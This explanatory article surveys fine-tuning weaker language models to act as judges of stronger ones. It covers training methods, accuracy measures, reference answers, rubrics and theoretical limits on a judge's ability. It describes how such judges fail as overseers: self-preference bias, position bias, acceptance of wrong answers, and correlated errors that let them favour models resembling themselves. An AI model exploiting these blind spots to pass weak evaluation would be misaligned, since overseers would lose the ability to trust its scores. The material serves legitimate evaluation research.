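# Fine-tuning a weaker evaluator to judge a stronger model

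## Judges, fine-tuning and the gap in question

Large language models (LLMs) write essays, code, proofs and advice, and their developers need to know how good the results are. A program can check the answer to a question that has one short correct answer, but most requests don't have one, and human graders are slow and expensive. Since 2023, developers have therefore handed much of the grading to other language models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". A judge, or evaluator, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another model, the tested model.

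Early judges were strong models evaluating weaker ones. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge pairs of chatbot answers and compared its choices with those of human experts. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with an expert 85% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The difficulty arises when the tested model is the strongest one available, because any model that judges it is then weaker. Developers can fine-tune the weaker model by training it further on chosen examples of judging. People disagree about how far this makes up for the weakness, partly because they mean different things by "weaker" and "make up for".

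### What goes into a judge and what comes out

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two responses and gives a verdict on which response is better, with or without an explanation. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which the question mentions that the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums and asks how many the band would have produced with two more. The first response is "4". The second breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The judge gives the first a 10 and the second a 1, and explains that the second never answers the question. Older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference answer, score the second response higher because it repeats the band's name.

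Pointwise judging scores each response on its own. The judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, receive one question and one response and return a label, aligned or misaligned, and a rating from 1 (fully aligned) to 9 (fully misaligned). Scoring ten models this way takes ten judgments per question, while comparing every pair takes 45. But Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores can miss small differences and tend to change when a different judge is used.

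Either format can be used with or without a reference, which is a correct answer supplied to the judge. One of Zheng and colleagues' test questions defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). If a response says 4, a reference-free judge has to calculate for itself that the answer is 0, while a reference-based judge only has to compare the 4 with the 0 it was given. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a judge whose input includes a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means and a sample answer that would earn a 5, so that the judge need not solve the task.

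The shortcut still requires someone to write the reference. A judge can write its own, and with one of the prompts in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, it does this before comparing two responses. But such a reference is only as good as the judge's ability to answer the question, which is in doubt when the tested model is stronger.

### Three ways to train a judge

Training data for a judge consists of inputs (a question with one or two responses) and the correct verdict on each input, called the ground truth. Most methods also need a worked explanation that ends in a verdict. The ground truth and the explanation can come from different sources, and the choice of sources matters a great deal.

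Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce written verdicts. In the simplest version, a stronger "teacher" model writes both the explanation and the verdict, and the student learns to imitate both. GPT-4 was the teacher for JudgeLM and Prometheus. The teacher's mistakes then enter the training data as if they were ground truth. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a safer method. It took mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. GPT-4o wrote several explained verdicts on each pair, and the SFT judges trained only on the verdicts that matched the answer key.

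Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses wrong verdicts. Each training example contains an input, a right verdict and a wrong one. Training makes the right verdict more probable, relative to the wrong one, than it was in the original model. The labels come from the same sources as for SFT, but the teacher must sometimes be wrong, so Singh and colleagues kept only inputs for which GPT-4o had produced at least one right and one wrong verdict.

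In the third method, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and verdict instead of copying a teacher's, and a program rewards it when the verdict matches the ground truth. Human votes could in principle serve as that ground truth, but the usual form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, relies on labels that a program can check, such as an answer key. This limits training to questions with checkable answers, which excludes much of what people want judged, such as essays and advice.

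Fine-tuned judges date from the middle of 2023. In June, Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. After training, about 65% of its verdicts stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, up from about 16%. The same month, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, trained Meta's LLaMA on 300,000 verdicts from GPT-3.5, after discarding those that flipped with the order of the responses. JudgeLM and Prometheus followed in October. Auto-J, which can compare two responses or score one, appeared the same year with training data from 58 kinds of scenario, according to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024). Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, list Auto-J's labels as human, while *Self-Judge* (2024) describes the model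 as distilled from GPT-4. PandaLM, JudgeLM, Prometheus and Auto-J all came close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on their own test sets, but Huang and colleagues found much weaker results when they tested each judge on a format it had not trained on.

### Measuring a judge

Two rates describe a pointwise judge that labels each response "correct" or "incorrect". The true positive rate is the share of correct responses it accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect responses it rejects. Zheng and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct when comparing pairs of answers. On ten mathematics questions, each run in both orders, it did so in 14 of 20 trials, a true negative rate of 30%. The rate rose to 70% when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 85% when GPT-4 answered the question in a separate call and then received its own answer as a reference.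 Twenty trials is very few, but a jump this large is hard to attribute to luck alone.

The agreement rate is the share of verdicts on which judge and ground truth coincide. It blends the two rates according to how often the tested model is right. If p is the share of correct responses, then

agreement = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (true negative rate).

This makes agreement with ground truth a misleading measure of a judge when the tested model is strong. If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every response will agree with ground truth on 90% of them without catching a single error.

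When ground truth is human opinion, a judge that follows the majority can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. If three people vote A, A and B, two of them chosen at random agree with probability one third, but a model that votes A agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability two thirds. GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans, compared with 81% between humans, may partly reflect this effect.

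Pairwise judges have a weakness of their own, position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or, less often, second). On pairs of deliberately similar answers, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 24% of the time. Consistent accuracy guards against this. The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and scores a point only if it picks the better response both times. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, over a test set P,

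Acc = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[V̂(x) = V\*(x) and V̂(x̄) = V\*(x̄)],

where x is a pair, x̄ the same pair in reverse order, V̂ the judge's verdict, V\* the correct one, and 1[…] equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A judge that always picks the first response scores 50% on ordinary accuracy if the better response comes first half the time, and 0% on this measure. A judge that tosses a fresh coin each time scores 25%, so figures in the thirties or forties, which look dismal at first sight, are above chance. Consistency without accuracy is worth little, though. Adding worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5%, yet its agreement with people stayed about the same.

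### Why anyone uses a weaker judge

The simplest reason to use a weaker judge is that there may be no stronger one. Developers typically use larger, more powerful models to judge smaller ones, and *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, notes this practice in training. But a newly released model that leads the field has no stronger model to judge it. Its developer can let it grade itself, use a rival of similar strength if there is one, pay people to judge it, or use a weaker model.

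A model that grades its own answers may favour them. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to tell whether the effect was real. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) later found little sign of it. Its protocol takes the median score from a panel of judges and bars models from judging themselves; allowing them to do so would have changed 6 of 318 classifications and no rankings. Because a median limits the influence of any one biased judge, this result is more reassuring about panels than about a strong model that grades itself alone.

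Cost is another consideration. Kim and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using GPT-4 to grade four models in four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000. The smallest JudgeLM, with 7 billion parameters, judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs. Those prices are old, but cost still affects the choice of judge. *UDHRBench*, from October 2026, used minimal-reasoning variants of its judges partly to save time and money.

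There are two further reasons to run the judge on one's own machines. Sending outputs to an outside company risks leaking them, which was a main concern of Wang and colleagues. The company can also change the model behind its service without notice, and then nobody can repeat earlier evaluations. Neither reason requires the judge to be weak, but the models a laboratory or university can download and keep have often been weaker than the best commercial ones.

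### Three gaps and four ways to close one

"Weaker" can refer to parameter count, to solving ability (how often the judge itself answers the question correctly) or to judging ability (how often its verdict matches ground truth). People switch between these meanings, but a judge can easily be weaker in one sense and not in another.

A smaller model can be better at solving problems than a larger one, and a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. In Singh and colleagues' tests on olympiad-style mathematics, Qwen-2.5-7B fell in a group of models that solved 42% to 50% of the problems on a single attempt, while the larger Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B fell in a group that solved 17% to 26%. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics trials, GPT-4 endorsed a wrong answer to an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the responses it was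 judging misled it. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites earlier work to the effect that models can be better at generating than at evaluating under some circumstances. When the tested model is the best available, no stronger solver can be brought in to judge it, so the hope behind fine-tuning is that a weaker model can become a better judge without becoming a better solver.

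Success also has several meanings. "Closing the gap" could mean that the fine-tuned judge

1. gives the same verdicts as a larger judge;
2. tells the stronger model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones;
3. estimates the stronger model's overall score correctly, whatever happens on single outputs;
4. grades reliably across all of the stronger model's abilities, and not just on some of them.

Results on fine-tuned judges often establish one of these but are quoted as if they established another. JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4, its teacher, more than 90% of the time, which shows how closely it matches a larger judge. A faithful copy of GPT-4 would also copy its tendency to accept wrong mathematics. A judge more accurate than its teacher would have to disagree with it, and would score lower on a test that treats the teacher's verdicts as correct.

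A judge can report the correct overall score even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60%. The judge accepts 72 of the correct answers and 8 of the 20 incorrect ones, so it reports the correct score of 80%. But 16 of its verdicts are wrong, because it also rejects 8 correct answers, which cancel out the 8 incorrect ones it accepts. Such a judge may be good enough for a leaderboard, but not for filtering out bad answers. Its score can also become inaccurate when the model changes. If the next version answers 95 questions correctly and the judge's two rates stay the same, the judge reports 87.5%, a gain of 7.5 points when the real gain is 15.

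An average score can also hide a judge's weakness on particular tasks. GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of chatbot comparisons, but with the default prompt it accepted most of the wrong mathematics answers it was given. The first test consisted mostly of chat preferences, so this weakness had little effect on the score. An average can similarly hide a judge's errors on a strong model's newest abilities when they make up a small part of the test set, and those are often the abilities the developer most wants to measure.

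### How this differs from weak-to-strong generalisation

A neighbouring line of research has a confusingly similar name and runs in the opposite direction. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when a weak model's labels train a strong one. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A large model then trained on those flawed labels. For comparison they trained the large model on correct labels as well, to see its ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

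(strong student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score),

so 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor and 1 that the bad labels cost nothing. With a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an added training term that favours confident predictions.

The result concerns a strong model trained by a weak supervisor, so it is not direct evidence that a weak model can judge a strong one. Burns and colleagues expected it to work because the strong student already has the relevant knowledge, and the supervisor needs only to draw it out. After training, the strong model gives the answers and the weak one is no longer used. With a fine-tuned judge, the weak model is the one being trained, usually on labels better than its own, and it then has to judge a model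 that knows more than it does.

The two lines of research overlap when someone uses a weak model's labels to train a strong model as a judge. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with reward models, which predict the response that people would prefer, and recovery was particularly poor. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), attributes the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective. Even so, a strong student can draw on its own knowledge when the labels are misleading, whereas a weak judge has only the knowledge its base model had before fine-tuning, what it learned from the judging examples, and any reference it is given.

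## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one

A weak judge may still be good enough if judging an answer takes less ability than producing it. The main argument for weaker judges has three premises:

1. Judging an answer takes less ability than producing one.
2. A small model has the ability that judging takes.
3. Training can get the model to use that ability in its verdicts.

If all three are true, a developer can fine-tune a small model to judge one that is far better at solving problems. Whether they are true depends on what the judge has to check.

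Solving a hard sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes only 27 short checks (each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 once) and a comparison with the printed clues. This requires no skill at solving sudokus. A small language model may still make mistakes in the checks, but training on worked examples could plausibly reduce them, and a short program would eliminate them.

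An obscure date is much harder to judge. Suppose someone asks when a minor railway branch line opened, and the response is "1874". Nothing in the response indicates whether it is right. A judge that knows the date could have answered the question itself. One that doesn't can reject only absurd dates, such as 1674, and a strong model's wrong answers will rarely be absurd. Small models also tend to store fewer such facts, and training on verdicts about other questions won't teach them the missing date.

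A long proof with one subtle error falls somewhere in between. Mathematicians can follow proofs that they could never have found, so judging seems easier here. But the judge has to check every step, and the false one probably looks true. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the judge assesses each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will raise a false alarm on about 40% of correct proofs, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395. A more lenient judge would raise fewer false alarms but miss the real error more often. To show that a step is false, the judge may also have to find a counterexample. Training could help by teaching the judge to check the steps one at a time, but it would still need to understand each one.

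### Trained verifiers for school mathematics

Researchers were training models to check answers before the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" existed. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that each take two to eight steps. They fine-tuned one model, the generator, to write solutions, and had it write 100 for each training problem. A program marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on the marked solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

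Adding a verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but only when there were enough training problems. Cobbe and colleagues believe that with few problems, the verifier memorised the correct answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

They also varied the sizes of the two models separately, and a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. The small verifier did help, since choosing at random among the 100 solutions would have gained nothing. But a larger generator also writes more correct solutions to choose from, which would raise the score with almost any verifier. The comparison is therefore a better guide to which model a developer should enlarge than to how accurately the small verifier judged the large model's solutions.

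Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish between one particular generator's solutions, instead of checking them thoroughly. Consistent with this, they found that performance with a 6-billion-parameter verifier improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400, but began to fall beyond that. More candidates make it more likely that the verifier will rate at least one wrong solution highly. Coarse heuristics may also stop working on a stronger model, whose remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious.

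The way the program marked solutions also limits the result. It counted a solution as correct if the final number was right, even if the reasoning was bad, so training did little to teach the verifier to find false steps that didn't affect the answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the long proof.

*Generative Verifiers*, a later paper, describes verifiers that write out their checks before giving a verdict. When such a verifier picked the best of 32 solutions from a fixed generator, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73.0% to 93.4%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, verifiers trained only on GSM8K raised the share from 28.0% to 44.6%. They had evidently learned something about checking mathematics that applies beyond grade-school problems.

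### Reading verdicts from a model's internal states

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (ICLR 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues propose the "Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis", which holds that accurate evaluation requires significantly less semantic capacity than generation. They suspect that small models make poor judges when prompted because they are bad at writing verdicts, even though they already contain the information needed for a good one.

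Their method, Representation-as-a-Judge, therefore skips the writing. It has four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B answers questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects: consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.
3. A small model, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reads the same grading prompt. Li and colleagues record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word or part of a word.
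4. They condense the hidden states into a short list of numbers, usually by averaging over the text, and fit a simple classifier that predicts DeepSeek-V3's score from them.

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. The small model itself does not change.

In the easier version of the task, the probe only has to separate high-quality answers (a score of 4 or 5) from the rest. Li and colleagues measure success by F1, which runs from 0% to 100% and falls with both false alarms and misses. They compared each probe with the same model prompted to write a verdict, across four small models, five aspects and three question sets, and the probe scored higher in all 60 comparisons. When Qwen3-1.7B judged the logic of answers to MATH problems, for example, F1 was 51% with a prompt and 84% with a probe. Predicting the exact score was harder, and the probes' F1 on that task ranged from 36% to 65%.

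Comparing a probe with a prompted model is somewhat unfair, because the probe was trained on examples of DeepSeek-V3's scores, while the prompted model had no information about how strict DeepSeek-V3 would be. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples is a fairer comparison, and Li and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-0.6B. Averaged over the 15 combinations of aspect and question set, F1 on the easier task was 52% for the prompted model, 50% for the fine-tuned model and 78% for the probe.

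The fine-tuned model appears to have learned very little. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of answers at each of the five score levels and counted three of the levels as low-quality, so a judge that called every answer low-quality would have an F1 of 45%. The fine-tuned model scored within half a point of that in six of the 15 cases. This is not strong evidence against fine-tuning, since there were typically fewer than 100 training examples per score level, and JudgeLM and Prometheus trained on far more. But it suggests that a small model can contain useful information about quality that a small amount of fine-tuning fails to bring out.

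How much the probes had learned is less clear. The test sets were small, with roughly 17 to 142 answers each, so the individual figures are rough. The probes also did badly on unfamiliar questions. When Li and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, or the reverse, the average F1 for Qwen3-1.7B on the easier task fell from 80% to 46%. This is a large drop, although they describe the results as comparable to those within a single question set. Both sets consist of mathematics problems, so a probe that could recognise faulty logic in one should also recognise it in the other. These probes seem to have relied heavily on features specific to the questions they were trained on.

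They were still useful as filters. Li and colleagues ranked Llama-3-8B's answers with a probe and fine-tuned an older model, Llama-2-7B, on the highest-ranked ones. That model did about as well as one trained on answers DeepSeek-V3 selected, and both generally did better than models trained on randomly selected answers.

None of this tests the hypothesis very directly, because the experiment compares two ways of getting a verdict from the same small model and doesn't compare judging with producing answers. The probes were also trained to match DeepSeek-V3's verdicts on answers from a fairly weak model, so they inherit its mistakes, as any judge trained on a teacher's verdicts does. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a small model can contain more information about an answer than its written verdicts show.

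### What an answer key does

A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, provided the answer comes from a source independent of the judge. A rubric, a set of software tests or a search engine can help in a similar way. Each replaces "is this right?" with an easier question, such as "does this match?" or "did the program pass?".

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models judge responses when given a reference answer. It used 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them for judging. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer (with worked reasoning where the question set included it) and another model's response, and labelled the response correct or incorrect. The questions came from eight sets covering mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting.

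The best judge, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters and was right 89.55% of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, was almost as accurate at 88.22%. The smallest models did worse. Llama-3.2-1B was right 66% of the time when it could reason at length and 43% when it had to answer within ten tokens (words or parts of words).

A judge could reach some of this accuracy without telling right answers from wrong ones. One of the two tested models solved 95% of the GSM8K problems and the other 82%, so a judge that accepted every response would have been right about 89% of the time on GSM8K. The best judges did well, scoring 92% to 97% on mathematics as a whole, but their lead over a judge that accepts everything may be smaller than it appears.

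On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the best judges scored only 76% to 80%. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that HellaSwag requires. That explanation is puzzling, because the judges were given the correct option and needed no common sense to see whether the response matched it. Perhaps they let their own view of the question influence the verdict instead of simply comparing the two. They may also have had trouble working out which option the response had chosen.

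Other results also suggest that small judges don't always use the answer key well. On WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B was right 71% of the time when it had to give its verdict within ten tokens and 95% when it could reason first. On mathematics, where the judge often has only to compare two numbers, eight of 13 judges did better under the ten-token limit. A prompt that told the judge to be lenient and forgive errors reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, even though it still had the correct answer. The same prompt barely affected Qwen3-14B.

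Adding judges is a poor substitute for an independent source. The best panel of three, voting by majority, was right 89.61% of the time. This was only 0.06 percentage points better than Phi-4 alone, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Letting judges debate their verdicts made them less accurate.

Laddha and colleagues also had the judges rate conversations from 1 to 5, a task with no single correct answer. They compared the ratings with those of two much larger models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Phi-4, which had been the best judge when given an answer key, came ninth with a correlation of only 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues call reference-free judging "a distinct, harder task" and leave it for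 future work, so their 89.55% can't be used to estimate how well a small model would judge without the answer.

### Weak judges with references and strong judges without

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They worked with experts to write 160 business and finance questions with answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' chatbot test. Six models answered the questions. Analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 responses, and Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, they compared one correct response with one incorrect response.

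The table gives results for three of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. The figures are Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the analysts on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
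| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, all three judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves. This weakens the claim that judging takes less ability than producing, at least for questions like these. GPT-4o's κ of 0.30 was still above chance, so it could sometimes tell a right answer from a wrong one without knowing the right one, but not reliably. It did worse on these questions when it wrote its own reference first, presumably because that reference was usually wrong.

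A human-written reference removed most of the difference. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. The table indicates that Qwen had this advantage because GPT-4o did so badly on the questions it could not answer. On questions it could answer, GPT-4o did better with its own reference (0.86) than Qwen did with a human-written one on either group of questions (0.78 and 0.63). The questions a judge cannot answer matter most when the tested model is stronger than the judge.

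GPT-4o was still the better judge when both judges had human-written references. A reference reduces the knowledge a judge needs, but the judge still has to read a long response, compare it with the reference and recognise when two differently worded answers agree. Fine-tuning could reasonably aim to improve these skills without making the judge a better solver.

But the reference has to be right. Of the 40 MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong or inconsistent reference answer written by GPT-4. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 made an arithmetic error, got 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that follows this reference will reject every correct response. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected many correct responses and sometimes did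 worse than with no reference or an unrelated one. Occasionally a judge detected that the reference was wrong and did not follow it.

Who had written the reference mattered much less. References by GPT-4o that people had checked and found correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones. This could save time, since each of the new finance questions took about an hour to create. But someone still has to be able to check the answer, and few people may be able to do that on the hardest tasks given to the strongest models. Judges also already tended to accept their own wrong answers too readily, and reading checked references they had written themselves made this worse.

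### Rubrics, tests and search

Many tasks have no single correct answer, but a rubric can break quality down into specific requirements. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in corporate finance, attaches a list of assertions to each question, such as that the response "defines uncommon acronyms on first use". A judge scores each assertion from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed. Almost any model should be able to check for undefined acronyms, and many such checks together can give a fairly detailed assessment.

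How much a rubric helps a weak judge depends on what the assertions require. Another of the *FORCE-Bench* assertions is that the response grounds its financial figures in cited sources. A judge can check for a citation without knowing any finance, but it can't tell from the response alone whether the source contains the figure. A rubric also may not penalise a mistake its author didn't expect. The judge in *FORCE-Bench* is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a large model, so the results don't show whether a small model would do as well with the same assertions.

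Another option is to give the judge evidence instead of a reference answer. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, gives its judge data from the date the question refers to. This suits questions with several acceptable answers, because the judge can check the figures in any of them. But judging is harder than with a reference answer, because the judge has to find the relevant figure and decide whether the response interprets it reasonably.

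A test suite makes software much easier to judge, because the judge can run the program and see which tests pass without being able to write the program. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests don't include, and the judge must understand the code to notice this. Whoever wrote the tests has already done the difficult part of the judging, and a judge who relies on the tests will miss whatever the test writer overlooked.

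A search tool helps most with the obscure date. A judge that finds a reliable history of the branch line only has to read the opening date and compare it with 1874, which a small model can easily do. The judge may still pick an unreliable page, or confuse the opening of the line with the opening of a station on it. Search helps much less with the long proof. If the theorem is new, there is no published proof to find, and if it is old, a published proof may differ so much that comparing the two is as hard as checking the long proof directly.

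### Where judging takes less than producing

Judging is clearly easier when the response contains everything needed to check it and the checks are short and routine. Examples are the sudoku, the factors of a large number, which the judge can multiply together, and a timetable that has to satisfy a list of constraints. Judging is also easier when the judge has a trustworthy reference and a correct response has to match one answer, even if that answer was extremely hard to find.

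Without a reference answer, the advantage of judging is smaller for long proofs and other extended reasoning, since each step may be easy to check even when the whole is not. It almost disappears for facts the judge doesn't know and can't look up. Many responses that developers want judged combine things that are easy and hard to check. A report on a company's finances, for instance, may contain sums a small judge can check, an argument it can only partly follow and a date it can't verify.

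## How a judge's own ability limits its verdicts

A judge with no reference, rubric or search tool must rely mostly on what it would have answered itself. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical model that puts an upper limit on how well a judge of a given solving ability can tell right answers from wrong ones. They wanted to know when a judge could replace the answer key in systems that improve a language model by repeatedly rewriting its instructions and keeping a rewrite only if the model then answers more questions correctly.

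### A judge that compares responses with its own answer

Chen and colleagues treat the judge as a "latent solver" and make three assumptions:

1. The judge works out its own answer, independently of the response it is judging, and is right with probability c.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have arrived at any of the wrong answers. If there are k possible answers, k − 1 of them are wrong.
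3. The judge approves a response that matches its own answer and rejects any other.

They measure success by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen correct response a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that can't tell correct responses from wrong ones has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. Unlike the agreement rate, AUC does not reward a judge for approving everything a strong model writes.

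The limit follows from the assumptions in a few steps. The judge approves a correct response exactly when its own answer is right, so it approves a share c of them. It approves a wrong response only if it has made the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − c, and it arrives at that particular wrong answer one time in k − 1, so it approves a share (1 − c)/(k − 1) of wrong responses. The judge puts a pair in the right order when it approves the correct response and rejects the wrong one, and it produces a tie when it treats both alike. Adding the probability of the right order to half the probability of a tie gives

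AUC = ½ × (1 + share of correct responses approved − share of wrong responses approved).

Substituting the two shares gives

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

With four possible answers, a judge that solves 25% of the questions is only guessing, and its AUC is 0.50. Solving 40% gives 0.60, and solving 90% gives 0.93. In general, with k possible answers, the judge has to solve more than 1 in k questions for its verdicts to be better than chance. A weak judge does better on free-text questions, because two wrong answers rarely match. As k grows, AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the fraction of questions the judge solves, so the AUC of a judge that solves 40% approaches 0.70.

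Random variation in the judge's scores moves AUC towards 0.5. Fine-tuning could therefore help by making verdicts more consistent, but on these assumptions it can't get the judge past the limit unless it also raises c.

The tested model's ability does not appear in the formula, so a stronger tested model does not lower the judge's AUC. However, the same AUC is less useful when errors are rare. Suppose the judge solves 60% of four-option questions and the tested model gets 95 out of 100 right. The judge rejects about four of the five wrong responses but also 38 of the 95 correct ones, so roughly nine in ten of its rejections are mistakes.

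### Mistakes the judge shares with the tested model

The independence assumption is generous, because language models learn from similar text and can fall for the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also give a version with ρ, the share of wrong responses that the judge endorses for whatever reason:

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ).

The judge that solves 60% of four-option questions endorses 13% of wrong responses and has an AUC of 0.73 if its mistakes are independent of the tested model's. If it instead endorses 35% of wrong responses, its AUC falls to 0.625. If it endorses 60%, it is useless, even though it solves 60% of the questions. Solving more than 1 in k questions is therefore necessary for a useful judge but not sufficient.

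An endorsement rate of 35% is plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce 33%. A judge that shared wrong answers at the 60% rate would endorse 35% of the tested model's wrong answers if it also got about 58% of those questions wrong.

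They also tried using each judge's own answers as the answer key, which is the latent-solver model taken literally. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves and too little to more accurate ones, because such a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. A tested model that was always right would score only c, the judge's own accuracy, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100%. Such a judge can't even estimate a stronger model's overall score without some correction.

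Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether real judges favour models that resemble them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of resemblance. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

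CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is the agreement they would reach, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each give the correct one of four options a probability of 0.8 on average. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than they would if their mistakes were independent.

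The experiment used nine judges, 39 tested models and 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 fields. The tested models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges then labelled the free-text answers correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer. The correlation between a model's CAPA with a judge and the share of its answers that the judge labelled correct averaged 0.84 across judges.

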